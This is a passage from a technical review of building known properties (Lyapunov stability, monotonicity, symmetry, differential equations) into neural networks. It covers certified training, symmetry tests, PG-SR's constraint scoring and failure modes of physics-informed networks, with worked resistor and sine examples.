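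Shi and colleagues also had to prevent a trivial solution. Their rule applies only where V is below a threshold, so training could satisfy it by raising V above the threshold almost everywhere, leaving hardly any states in the region of attraction. They therefore add a penalty when too few randomly chosen states have V below the threshold.

The table compares their networks with earlier ones trained on counterexamples. In the rows marked "estimated", the controller has only sensor readings, and the errors in its estimate of the state count as extra state variables. Each share is the volume of the proven region divided by the volume of the box that Shi and colleagues searched.

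| System | State variables | Verification time, counterexamples | Verification time, certified | Proven share, counterexamples | Proven share, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 42% | 88% |
| Pendulum, estimated | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 27% | 52% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 0.06% | 1% |
| Quadrotor, estimated | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.0007% | 0.1% |

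Part of the gain comes from giving the verifier the boxes from training, so it doesn't have to start splitting from scratch. Without them, verification took 144 seconds for the quadrotor with six variables and was still unfinished after 12 hours for the one with eight. In the tutorial, the gain for the quadrotor is smaller, with certified training making the network five times faster to verify. Certified training often takes longer than training on counterexamples, and took 1.5 hours for the quadrotor with six variables, so it saves the most time overall when verification is the slowest step.

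Certified training can also fail. Li and colleagues ran each method five times per system. Certified training succeeded in 20% to 100% of runs, depending on the system, and an earlier counterexample method succeeded in 60% to 100%. Their own two-stage method succeeded in every run, but for systems with six or more variables they did not require a full proof to count a run as a success.

### System sizes and verification times

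No system in the table has more than eight state variables. The time needed for a proof depends heavily on the form of the rule. Shi and colleagues treat time as a series of steps, so their verifier only compares V at one state with V at the next. For continuous motion, the verifier must also bound the slopes of V and multiply them by the rates at which the state variables change, which makes the bounds looser. Shi and colleagues verified a four-variable cart-pole in 2.7 seconds. Li and colleagues needed 21 hours for a cart-pole in continuous time, though for a far larger region of attraction.

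Those 21 hours were still an improvement, because dReal gave no answer for the cart-pole. On six problems with two variables, dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours, while α-β-CROWN took three or four seconds. For a quadrotor with six variables, Li and colleagues proved in 58 hours that it cannot leave a certain set of states, but not that it settles. They had no proof for a quadrotor in three dimensions, which has 12 variables. More than a million simulated motions all reached the target, but a longer gradient search often still found states that broke the rule.

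The decrease rule takes much longer to verify than positivity. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports successful training from all four random starts for both a pendulum and an industrial robot arm. Verification took about a second for the pendulum. For the arm, proving that V is positive took under ten seconds on a graphics processor, but proving that V decreases took five to ten hours.

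*SCORE* (2026) gives up formal proof to handle systems with more variables. In its tests on a linear system with a ten-minute limit, methods that combined neural networks with SMT solvers handled only two variables, while SCORE's statistical estimate of the worst violation handled 500. The test is somewhat artificial, because engineers can find a Lyapunov function for a stable linear system by solving a set of linear equations.

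Formal proofs are possible for much larger systems if the system has a helpful structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) studies systems in which a larger starting state always leads to larger later states, as when more cars on a road mean more cars further along it. Checking a barrier function at a limited number of places along the edge of the safe region is enough to prove that such a system is safe. The method certified the safety of a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659, but it did not prove that either network settles at a target.

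### Monotone predictions

We can impose some rules after training by correcting the output of a network g. Replacing negative outputs with 0 makes every output non-negative, and subtracting g(0) from every output makes the output at 0 zero. Monotonicity is harder to impose because it relates the outputs at different inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that even checking whether a trained network is monotone is as hard in the worst case as verifying that small changes to an image don't affect its classification.

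In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) nevertheless found a correction that guarantees monotonicity for any ReLU network. Suppose r2 is 3 ohms, and a network predicts a combined resistance of 0.8, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.7 ohms when r1 is 1, 2, 3 and 4 ohms. The combined resistance should never fall as r1 rises, but the prediction falls from 1.3 to 1.2 ohms when r1 rises from 2 to 3 ohms. The upper correction replaces each output with the highest output at that input or any smaller one, which gives 0.8, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.7. The lower correction uses the lowest output at that input or any larger one, which gives 0.8, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.7. Both results are monotone, and Sivaraman and colleagues choose the one with the lower error on the training data.

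Real inputs are not limited to four values, so an SMT solver finds the highest or lowest output each time the user asks for a prediction. If several inputs should have a monotone effect, the solver must search over all of them together, because correcting each one separately may not give a monotone result. Searching for one prediction is much easier than searching for the worst violation anywhere. On a car fuel economy data set, it added a few seconds, compared with 48 minutes for the full search on a single input. A few seconds per prediction is still too slow for many uses, and the delay grows with network size.

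The same search can supply counterexamples for training. Sill and Abu-Mostafa penalized violations on random pairs of nearby points. Sivaraman and colleagues instead take each training point and find the inputs that contradict it most, however far away they are. These inputs have no measured labels, so for numerical predictions the method labels the training point and its counterexamples with the average of the network's outputs at those points. In the resistor example, the inputs with outputs of 1.3 and 1.2 would both get the label 1.25, although their true values are 1.2 and 1.5. The new labels remove the violation, but the network still has to learn the right values from the measured data.

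Sivaraman and colleagues tested this on the fuel economy data and on Boston house prices, which should fall as crime increases and rise with the number of rooms. The table gives mean squared errors on test data.

| Data and monotone inputs | Ordinary network | Correction only | Counterexample training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy: weight | 9.33 | 9.19 | 9.04 | 8.92 |
| Fuel economy: weight, engine displacement and horsepower | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.63 | 8.81 |
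| House prices: rooms | 14.37 | 14.19 | 12.24 | 11.54 |
| House prices: crime | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.66 | 11.07 |

The correction alone provided the guarantee with little change in error. Counterexample training lowered the error in every row, but the results varied by about 2 to 3 between splits of the data, so the smaller gains on fuel economy could be due to chance. Accuracy hardly changed on two classification tasks, predicting heart disease and income. Using both techniques together also gave lower errors on fuel economy and house prices than two kinds of network that are monotone by construction.

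Counterexample training reduced the number of violations on the test data by 62% on average. It removed all of them in some cases but not in most, so only the correction at prediction time guarantees a monotone result.

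## What if the assumed property is false or only roughly true?

Sivaraman and colleagues' correction makes a network's predictions monotone even if the true function is not. Any method that enforces a property has this weakness, because a model g with the property must be wrong somewhere if the target function f lacks it. For a symmetry, we can calculate how large the error is.

### The error that no symmetric model can avoid

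Any function of two inputs is the sum of a symmetric part s and an antisymmetric part a:

s(r1, r2) = (f(r1, r2) + f(r2, r1))/2

a(r1, r2) = (f(r1, r2) − f(r2, r1))/2

Swapping the inputs leaves s unchanged and reverses the sign of a. Suppose g is symmetric and every input is as likely as its mirror image. If E stands for the average over inputs, the mean squared error is

E[(f − g)²] = E[(s − g)²] + 2E[(s − g)a] + E[a²]

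The middle term is zero because (s − g)a has opposite values at an input and its mirror image. The first term is zero when g = s and positive otherwise. So the error is at least E[a²], no matter how flexible the model is or how much data we have.

For example, two resistors in series have a combined resistance of r1 + r2. Suppose the second resistor's meter reads low, and the true resistance is 1.1 times the reading. As a function of the two readings, the combined resistance is then f = r1 + 1.1 r2. Its symmetric part is 1.05(r1 + r2), and its antisymmetric part is 0.05(r2 − r1). If the readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 ohm, the average of (r2 − r1)² is 1/6, so a symmetric model's mean squared error is at least 0.0025/6, or about 0.00042. Its root-mean-square error is at least 0.02 ohms, about 2% of the average output.

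Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove a general version in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*. For any group of transformations assumed to leave the output unchanged, the squared error is at least the variance of f within each orbit, averaged over the orbits. The bound depends on how often each input occurs. If an input makes up a share p of the occurrences of itself and its mirror image, the variance within the pair is 4p(1 − p)a². With p = 0.9, the minimum error is 36% of what it would be with equal shares. If the mirror image never occurs, the minimum is zero.

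A false symmetry can still do harm in that last case by making the function harder to learn. Wang and colleagues trained a robot to push one object to the left and another to the right. The two sides of the workspace had different shades of gray, so no scene had an exact mirror image in the data. A network that had to mirror its action whenever the scene was mirrored could tell left from right only by learning the shades. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

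Another experiment used a digit classifier whose output could not change when the image was reflected or turned by a multiple of 90 degrees. Because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, the theoretical prediction was an accuracy of at most 90% on printed digits. The classifier reached 92.5%, probably because the two digits are not exact rotations of each other in some fonts. An ordinary network reached 96.6%. The constraint reduced accuracy to 63% for 6 and 76% for 9, and changed it little for the other digits.

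A symmetry penalty with a finite weight w causes only part of this error, because the g that minimizes the penalized loss keeps a fraction 1/(1 + 4w) of the true asymmetry.

### Why a slightly false property can still help

When data are scarce, an unconstrained model also learns some asymmetry from noise. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021) shows that if f is exactly symmetric, a model's antisymmetric part is all error, so removing it can only help. If f is slightly asymmetric, removing that part eliminates its noise but also loses the true asymmetry.

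*Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation* (Nembé, 2026) gives the exact trade-off for covariance estimates, and the same algebra applies here. Averaging g with its mirror image removes the squared error in g's antisymmetric part and adds E[a²].

Suppose we fit c1 r1 + c2 r2 to n measurements of the series resistors, with noise of 0.1 ohms. The noise adds about 0.01/n to the squared error for each of the two coefficients. Replacing both coefficients with their average removes one of these contributions but adds 0.00042, so it reduces the error when n is below 24. The table gives the approximate root-mean-square errors in ohms.

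| Measurements | Separate coefficients | Averaged coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| 24 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.021 |

The best penalty weight in this example is 6/n, so it should shrink as n grows, as in Sill and Abu-Mostafa's formula. But we can calculate the weight only if we know how asymmetric f is.

A badly wrong property can hurt even with little data. In the exchange-rate experiment, Abu-Mostafa also trained networks on the opposite of the symmetry, and they did worse than networks trained without any hint. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) found that a constraint based on the wrong group of transformations was worse than no constraint, although it restricted the model as much as the right one. A true symmetry therefore does not help merely by restricting the model.

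Enforcing even an exact symmetry can increase error if the inputs have very different variances. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) derives the errors for linear regression. Suppose r1 has a variance of 1 and r2 a variance of 0.01, so the data determine c2 poorly. Averaging the fitted coefficients passes the error in c2 on to c1, and by the paper's formula the squared error grows about 13-fold. Training on mirrored data instead roughly halves the original squared error.

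### Testing a property before using it

If we cannot swap the inputs and measure again, we have to test a symmetry on existing data, which rarely contain exact mirror images but may contain points close to them. *Testing for Geometric Invariance and Equivariance* (Christie, 2022) develops tests that run before any model is trained. One of these tests uses a limit on how fast f can change. *Estimating Maximal Symmetries of Regression Functions via Subgroup Lattices* (Christie and Aston, 2023) also describes this test.

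The combined resistance R of two parallel resistors rises by at most 1 ohm for each ohm added to either input. Suppose we measure 1.2 ohms at (2, 3) and 1.5 ohms at (3.1, 2). If R is symmetric, its value at (3.1, 2) must be within 0.1 ohms of R(2, 3), so the difference of 0.3 ohms must come from noise or asymmetry. Christie and Aston's test counts such discrepancies over many random pairs and compares the count with what noise alone could produce. They also choose among many possible symmetries. With enough data, their method may miss a true symmetry but is very unlikely to report a false one.

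Small violations are hard to detect when data are scarce. In the series example, the difference between the two coefficients is one standard error with 24 measurements and two with 96. Even with 96, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the asymmetry only about half the time. So assuming symmetry starts to do harm well before we can reliably tell that it is false, although the harm is still small then.

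*AI Feynman* (2019) describes how to look for symmetries nobody has proposed. The program first fits a neural network to the data, which lets it evaluate the function at any input. It then adds the same amount to two inputs and checks whether the output changes. If the change is less than seven times the network's validation error, the program replaces the two inputs with their difference. It has similar tests for sums, products and ratios. *A framework for learning symbolic turbulence models from indirect observation data* (2025) gives the example of heat flowing through the wall of a pipe:

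2πκL(T1 − T2)/ln(r2/r1)

Here κ is a constant, L is the length of the pipe, and the other inputs are the temperatures and radii of its inner and outer surfaces. The tests replace the temperatures with their difference and the radii with their ratio, leaving three inputs instead of five.

Passing such a test shows only that any violation is too small to detect given the network's error. Swapping the inputs of r1 + 1.1 r2 typically changes the output by 0.04, so the function passes as symmetric when the network's error is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.07, but fails when the error is 0.005 and the threshold is 0.035. AI Feynman can also miss an exact property. *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out that it does not reliably recognize functions of x1 + 2x2, because it tests only the plain sum x1 + x2. The function r1 + 1.1 r2 has the same form as x1 + 2x2.

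The network can also break a symmetry that f has. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) tests this with a yes-or-no rule about the median, spread and range of a list of numbers. The rule's answer cannot depend on the order of the numbers. For lists of eight numbers, reordering typically moved the network's predicted probabilities by 0.141 from their average after 1,000 training examples, and by 0.024 after 100,000. For lists of 32, the shift was still 0.151 after 100,000 examples. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026) describes another cause: a model too small for the full symmetric solution fits better by breaking the symmetry. It recommends checking first whether the data are symmetric.

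SymLang, a system for discovering equations of motion, tests for properties and builds the ones it finds into the grammar of its formulas (Baig and Gillani, 2026, *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations*). It drops time as an input if including it does not improve the fit on held-out data, and it requires the law of motion to be odd if a measured asymmetry is below 5%. For r1 + 1.1 r2, a similar ratio for swapping r1 and r2 would be 3.6%, so a fixed 5% threshold would enforce the false symmetry even with a million measurements.

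SymLang's published formula for oddness also tests the wrong function. It compares the path x(t) with −x(−t), but the property concerns the law f in dx/dt = f(x). For example, if f is always 1, the path x = t passes the test even though f is not odd. Despite this flaw, SymLang often works well. With 10% noise, it recovered the exact form of 83.7% of 133 systems, 22.4 percentage points more than the next-best method.

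Held-out data can show that a property is false but cannot prove that it is true. In *SysBio-SR*, Rao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested equation-discovery programs on models of biological reactions. On one system, several programs produced equations that matched the measured curves almost perfectly, even though some or all of their terms were wrong. Similarly, a model with a false symmetry may predict well if the held-out inputs come from the region where the symmetry nearly holds.

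If we already have the equations of motion, we can search for their symmetries without a statistical test. Kahlmeyer, Merk and Giesen (2025) do this in *Discovering Symmetries of ODEs by Symbolic Regression* by searching for formulas that satisfy the exact mathematical condition for a symmetry. They found some symmetries that standard computer algebra programs could not.

### Letting training relax the symmetry

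A conflict between the data and a property can also show up during training. In *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025) build each network layer from a symmetric part plus γ times an unrestricted part. Training starts with γ = 1, and a Lagrange multiplier pushes γ toward zero. If γ keeps oscillating, or settles while the multiplier stays away from zero, they take this as evidence that the data break the symmetry. A second version of the method loosens the constraint most in the layers where the multiplier is largest.

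The test used motion-capture recordings and a network that treats all directions in space alike. For a running person, the second version reduced the squared error from 0.353 to 0.238. Gravity is a plausible reason, since a runner turned upside down would not move the same way. For a walking person, the error fell from 0.085 to 0.074, a drop about as large as the variation between experimental runs.

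A persistent multiplier can also come from noise. In the earlier short-circuit example, the multiplier approached 2 even though the zero condition was true, because the only measurement was wrong by 1 ohm. Repeating the measurement would distinguish noise from a false property. As measurements accumulate, the multiplier shrinks toward zero if the property is true and the errors average out, but stays away from zero if the property is false.

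An improvement from relaxing a symmetry doesn't prove that the symmetry is false. Manolache and colleagues relaxed the symmetry during training and restored it at the end, using simulated particles whose physics is exactly symmetric. The error fell from 0.0056 to 0.0038, apparently because the extra freedom made training easier. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) also learns how far to relax each layer, and proves that the unrestricted part's weight ends up below a limit that depends on how asymmetric the data are and is zero for exactly symmetric data.

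Some symmetries hold only for small transformations. A 6 turned by 10 degrees is still a 6, but 18 such turns make it a 9. The acceptable rotations therefore do not form a group, because a group must include every combination of its members. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023) takes the theory of how symmetry reduces error and extends it to such partial sets.

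The model's symmetry can also be approximate. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025) shows that averaging a model over roughly log(N)/ε of N transformations can make it symmetric to within ε. For ten parallel resistors and ε = 0.01, this takes on the order of 1,500 orderings instead of all 3.6 million. If f is only approximately symmetric, the model's remaining asymmetry may not matter.

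### Properties that language models propose

PG-SR, a method by Xiao and colleagues, checks each formula against properties that a language model drafted and human experts approved. Language models also write the formulas. They first produce a varied set from a statistical summary of the data, then improve the best ones over up to 10,000 attempts, periodically making repairs based on where the errors are largest.

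The score tightens gradually. Within each subpopulation, PG-SR rescales the formulas' fit to a number q between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best. A formula that passes the check scores 0.4 + 1.2q. One that fails scores

(1 − φ)(0.4 + 1.2q) − 1.2φ, where φ = (60^t − 1)/59

and t is the share of the attempts used so far. At the start φ is 0, so failing costs nothing. Halfway through, φ is only 0.11, and the best-fitting violator still outscores any passing formula with q below 0.73. After about 80% of the attempts, every violator ranks below every formula that passes.

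Xiao and colleagues compared PG-SR with 13 other methods and report that it had the lowest error on all five data sets, both within and outside the range of the training data. The table shows two of the data sets and some of the stronger competitors, with errors as fractions of the output's variance. LLM-SR, LaSR and DrSR also use language models.

| Method | *E. coli* growth, in range | *E. coli* growth, out of range | Stress in aluminum, in range | Stress in aluminum, out of range |
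|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 0.151 | 0.710 | 0.0187 | 0.0772 |
| LLM-SR | 0.00934 | 0.0122 | 0.0210 | 0.0860 |
| LaSR | 0.00846 | 0.100 | 0.0204 | 0.0877 |
| DrSR | 0.0949 | 0.223 | 0.0242 | 0.141 |
| PG-SR | 0.00132 | 0.00159 | 0.0149 | 0.0463 |

The gain was much larger for *E. coli*, whose data come from an invented formula, than for aluminum, whose data are real measurements. All the figures are the best of several runs, so they do not show how reliable each method is. PG-SR also had information that the other methods lacked. When Xiao and colleagues gave PySR and LLM-SR the same checker and scoring, both predicted better outside the range of the data but still did worse than PG-SR. The properties therefore explain part of PG-SR's advantage, and the rest comes from its search.

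They also removed parts of PG-SR one at a time, using the *E. coli* data.

| Version | In range | Out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.00132 | 0.00159 |
| No initial set of formulas | 0.00570 | 0.0509 |
| Violators discarded at once | 0.00128 | 0.298 |
| No repairs | 0.0875 | 0.191 |

Immediately discarding every formula that violated a constraint raised the error outside the data's range almost 190-fold but barely changed the error within it. Xiao and colleagues explain that the search depends on flawed formulas as intermediate steps, which fits Fox and colleagues' finding that strict rejection stalls a search. The result also shows that the constraints can guarantee little, since the strict version's formula passed the check and fitted the data as well as the full method's, yet was far less accurate outside the data's range.

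Another *E. coli* test varied the quality of the properties. The full set gave the lowest error. A weak set, which stated only that growth is best at 37°C and pH 7, gave part of the benefit. A wrong set, which stated that growth is best at 15°C and pH 4, did about as well as no properties. Xiao and colleagues credit the gradual scoring, which lets the data keep their influence. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because candidates that violate the properties rank last for the final fifth of the search. One test on one data set is also little evidence that the method is generally safe to use when the properties are false.

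The paper's theorem does not protect against false constraints. It shows that Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of formulas can fit random noise, does not rise when constraints remove formulas from the set. This is true of any subset, including one that false constraints select. The claimed benefit depends on the separate assumption that the true formula satisfies every constraint. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) states the trade-off more fully for a system in which a language model restricts PySR's search: the restriction helps only if the easier search outweighs the loss from excluding good formulas.

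In PG-SR's published example, a language model proposes the plausible but false property that growth must be negative at extreme temperatures because the bacteria die. In the formula that generated the data, growth approaches zero at high temperatures but never becomes negative. The expert in the example describes growth as dropping to zero, and the final program accepts growth below 0.000001, so whether the true formula passes depends on its constants. In a system such as Zhang and colleagues' AutoSR, where a better fit cannot compensate for breaking a mandatory requirement, a false requirement like this could rule out the correct law.

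Checking proposed properties against the data catches some of these mistakes, but the program's temperature rule applies only above 100°C, where a laboratory growing *E. coli* is unlikely to have measurements.

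## How does this differ from physics-informed neural networks?

Someone who has no formula for f may still know a differential equation that f satisfies, which relates the value of f at each point to how fast f changes there. Many laws of physics are differential equations. A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, learns f from a penalty for violating such an equation. The name comes from *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017), whose journal version appeared in 2019. Researchers had already applied neural networks to differential equations in the 1990s.

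### Learning the sine from its equation

Take the equation u″ = −u with the starting conditions u(0) = 0 and u′(0) = 1. It describes a weight on a spring that passes its resting position at speed 1, and its solution is sin x. If a network g stands in for u, the loss is

L(g) = (1/N) Σ (g″(xₙ) + g(xₙ))² + w₁ g(0)² + w₂ (g′(0) − 1)²

The violation is g″ + g, known as the residual in the PINN literature. The inputs xₙ, called collocation points, are virtual examples without labels.

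The program computes g″ by automatic differentiation. A network is a chain of simple operations with known derivatives, and the chain rule combines these into the derivative of the whole network. Differentiating twice this way gives g″, exact up to rounding. The network has to be smooth, however. A ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so its g″ is zero almost everywhere, the residual reduces to g, and training would push every output toward zero. PINNs therefore commonly use smooth units such as the hyperbolic tangent.

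| Candidate | Residual at x = 2 | g(0)² | (g′(0) − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x − x³/6 | −1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cos x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| sin x | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the sine makes all the terms zero at every x. Let d be the difference between two solutions. Then d″ = −d, and both d and d′ start at zero. The derivative of d² + d′² is 2dd′ + 2d′d″, which is zero because d″ = −d. So d² + d′² is zero everywhere, and the two solutions are the same.

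The LGML sine experiment used g² + g′² = 1 instead. Differentiating that gives 2g′(g + g″) = 0, which holds wherever g″ = −g or g is flat. The extra factor g′ allowed the constants and the curves with flat stretches.

Raissi and colleagues tested the method on Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which a smooth wave steepens into a sharp front. The network's error was 0.067% after about a minute of training with 100 points for the starting and boundary conditions and 10,000 collocation points. But the error varied erratically with the number of collocation points, from 27% with 4,000 to 0.068% with 7,000 and 0.22% with 8,000. Raissi and colleagues had no proof that training would succeed, but expected good accuracy whenever the equation has a unique solution, the network is flexible enough and there are enough collocation points.

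### What an equation determines

Physics-informed neural networks use a loss of the same form as the one for symmetries, zero conditions and sign rules, but the properties differ in how much information they give about the function.

| | Differential equation | Symmetry under swapping | Zero condition or sign rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares | The output and its slopes at one input | Outputs at two inputs, which may be far apart | One output with a fixed value or bound |
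| Needs derivatives | Yes | No | No |
| Can determine f without measurements | Yes, with enough starting or boundary conditions | No | Not usually |

The combined resistance R of two parallel resistors also satisfies a differential equation. Its slope with respect to r1 is r2²/(r1 + r2)², and R/r1 is r2/(r1 + r2), so

∂R/∂r1 = (R/r1)²

At (2, 3), both sides of the equation are 0.36. The candidate "half the smaller input" passed every earlier test but fails this one, because its slope there is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.25.

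For a fixed r2, the solutions of the equation are 1/R = 1/r1 + c for any constant c. The zero condition does not determine c, since R goes to zero with r1 for every c. Symmetry narrows the solutions to 1/R = 1/r1 + 1/r2 + k, where k acts like a hidden third resistor, and a single measurement would then determine k. The rule R(r, r) = r/2 determines c without a measurement. But a user is unlikely to know this equation without knowing the formula for R. R/r1 is the share of the current that flows through the first resistor, and anyone who can derive the equation from that can also derive R.

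PINNs can also use measurements. If the stiffness k in u″ = −ku is unknown, we can add the squared error on a few measured values to the loss and let training adjust k together with the network. Estimating k this way is called an inverse problem, while solving a fully known equation is called a forward problem. In a forward problem, the true solution makes every term of the loss zero, so finite weights on the terms don't bias the answer as they do with noisy data, though they still affect whether training finds it.

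A differential equation links each point only to its immediate surroundings, so the starting conditions determine a distant value only through the points in between. Suppose the collocation points for u″ = −u are 0, 0.5, 1 and so on, and g follows sin x up to 3.1, drops smoothly to 0 by 3.4 and stays there. Both sin x and 0 satisfy the equation, so the residual is zero at every collocation point and the loss is zero, even though almost every output beyond 3.1 is wrong. Missing a symmetry violation does less damage, because the error doesn't carry over to inputs further along.

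If the residual is small everywhere, not just at the collocation points, the error is often small too. For u″ = −u with exact starting conditions, a residual of at most δ between 0 and 2π keeps the error below 4δ. For u″ = u, the error can reach 267δ over the same range because small disturbances grow exponentially. The same loss can therefore correspond to very different accuracy for different equations.

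### Unbalanced gradients

Derivatives magnify fast wiggles. Adding a ripple of 0.01 sin(10x) to the correct solution of u″ = −u changes the output by at most 0.01 but the residual by up to 0.99, so the squared residual is nearly 10,000 times the squared error.

Wang, Teng and Perdikaris (2020) showed in *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in physics-informed neural networks* how this imbalance can spoil training. When the solution to an equation with a second derivative has the form sin(Cx), their bound on the gradient of the residual loss grows as C⁴, while their bound for the boundary conditions does not grow with C. Training then mostly reduces the residual, and the network can converge to a wrong solution because the equation has infinitely many solutions without its boundary conditions.

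Wang, Teng and Perdikaris ran their main test on the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady waves, with the solution sin(πx) sin(4πy). After 40,000 training steps, an ordinary PINN had an error of about 16% and fitted the boundary poorly. They then adjusted the boundary weight during training. At each update, they divided the largest gradient of the residual loss by the average gradient of the boundary loss, and moved the weight toward this ratio. The error fell to 1.3%, and a network with a different structure reduced it to 0.37%.

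They also found that the curvature of the residual loss reached about 10⁵ in some directions. This limits the step size of gradient descent to 0.00002, which slows progress in the flatter directions, as a very large penalty weight would. Numerical analysts call a problem stiff when its scales differ this much.

### Low loss with a wrong solution

Some failures remain even with better weights. The standard hard case is the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, which describes a pattern moving at speed β without changing shape. If the pattern starts as sin x on a loop of length 2π, the solution is sin(x − βt). In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) trained PINNs on this equation for t from 0 to 1.

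| Speed β | Error, ordinary training | Error, gradually raising β |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

These failures contradict what Raissi and colleagues expected, because the equation has a unique solution. Changing the penalty weight altered the error but did not solve the problem. In the last column, Krishnapriyan and colleagues first trained the network at a low speed, then used the result as the starting point for a higher one. The network could therefore represent the solution, but training had failed to find it. On equations that combine a chemical reaction with diffusion, training on one short time interval after another reduced errors from 51%–96% to 1%–3%.

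Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that training got stuck at a poor local minimum with a high loss. That explanation doesn't fit later experiments, which found losses close to zero in failed networks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, blamed rounding instead. Neural networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. The usual optimizer for PINNs, L-BFGS, stops when its steps become too small, and rounding in 32-bit numbers makes it stop too early. All 2,000 random starting points they tried for the convection equation led to failure. But when they continued training a failed network with 64-bit numbers, the loss fell a little further and the error dropped steeply, so there was no barrier in the loss between the wrong solution and the right one.

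Andersen and Matsubara (2026) argue in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* that the failed networks overfit the collocation points. This third explanation matches the example of the sine that drops to zero between collocation points. They plotted the residual of failed networks and found that it dipped at the collocation points and was large between them. On the wave equation, a 64-bit network that had worked with 10,201 collocation points failed with 144. To address this, they penalize the slope of the residual as well as its size, so that a low residual at one point extends to its surroundings. The table gives average errors relative to the size of the solution. The 32-bit and 64-bit columns come from Xu and colleagues.

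| Equation | 32-bit | 64-bit | 64-bit with slope penalty | Points, 64-bit | Points, slope penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 50 | 69% | 0.59% | 0.0005% | 10,403 | 800 |
| Reaction | 98% | 2.7% | 0.001% | 10,403 | 456 |
| Wave | 27% | 0.80% | 0.04% | 10,504 | 444 |
| Allen–Cahn | 97% | 1.6% | 0.01% | 10,504 | 4,396 |

The gains from the slope penalty are large, but the last two methods also use different networks. Andersen and Matsubara trained for up to a million steps, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

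Their title also claims more than their evidence supports. Their failed convection network had 400 collocation points inside the domain. On a 20-by-20 grid, the pattern moves about 40% of a wavelength between one row of points and the next, so the network could easily overfit. Xu and colleagues used a grid 25 times denser and rescued the failed network without adding points, which suggests that early stopping was the main problem there. On the Allen–Cahn equation, a model of how two phases of a material separate, Andersen and Matsubara themselves found that 32-bit training stalled without overfitting and that 64-bit numbers fixed it. Overfitting and early stopping therefore both seem to cause failures.

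Comparing the residual loss at the training points with the loss at new random points can reveal overfitting. This simple test needs no labels, yet Andersen and Matsubara report that they had not seen anyone make this comparison for PINNs before.

The choice of optimizer matters too. *Towards solving General Relativity with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) reports much faster convergence and higher accuracy with a method that estimates the curvature of the loss than with Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks. But *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning* (2026) argues that such optimizers and 64-bit numbers are not enough to prevent the failures. In *LIGO-PINN*, Anurag, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) object that tuning weights takes a lot of computation, that the order in which to raise the difficulty is unclear when an equation has several parameters,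 and that choosing new collocation points still fails on complex equations. They train the network's starting values instead. The 2,000 failures from random starts are consistent with this idea, since gradually raising β also works by supplying a better start.

### Adaptive sampling and the counterexample loop

The closest relative of a counterexample loop in this field is adaptive sampling, which adds collocation points where the equation fails most. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive study of non-adaptive and residual-based adaptive sampling*, describe the original version, residual-based adaptive refinement:

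1. Train the network on an initial set of collocation points.
2. Draw a dense set of new points and compute the residual at each.
3. Add the points with the largest residuals to the training set.
4. Train again and return to step 2, until the program reaches a limit on points or training steps.

As with Lyapunov functions, the new points need no labels or oracle. The main difference from a counterexample loop is that there is no clear pass or fail. A trained network almost never satisfies a differential equation exactly, so nearly every input is a counterexample in the strict sense. Refinement adds the points with the largest residuals it finds, even if those residuals are small.

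DeepXDE, an early software library for PINNs, also has a weaker stopping rule than LGML. It stops refinement when the mean residual falls below a threshold, according to *Scientific Machine Learning through Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2022). The mean can be below the threshold even if the residual is large in a small area, whereas LGML stops only when its solver finds no violation above the tolerance anywhere.

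Another difference arises because the equation is local. When a candidate breaks a zero condition, the violation at an input equals the error there, whereas the equation's residual can be small where the output is wrong. For the curve that follows the sine and then drops to 0, the residual is large only between 3.1 and 3.4, although the outputs are wrong from there on. Refinement would correctly add points in that gap, where the curve needs repair, but the residual doesn't show how far the error extends. Training may also just move the drop to another gap.

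Adding only the worst points can neglect the rest of the domain. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a method that redraws all the points, with a probability density proportional to

εᵏ / (average of εᵏ) + c

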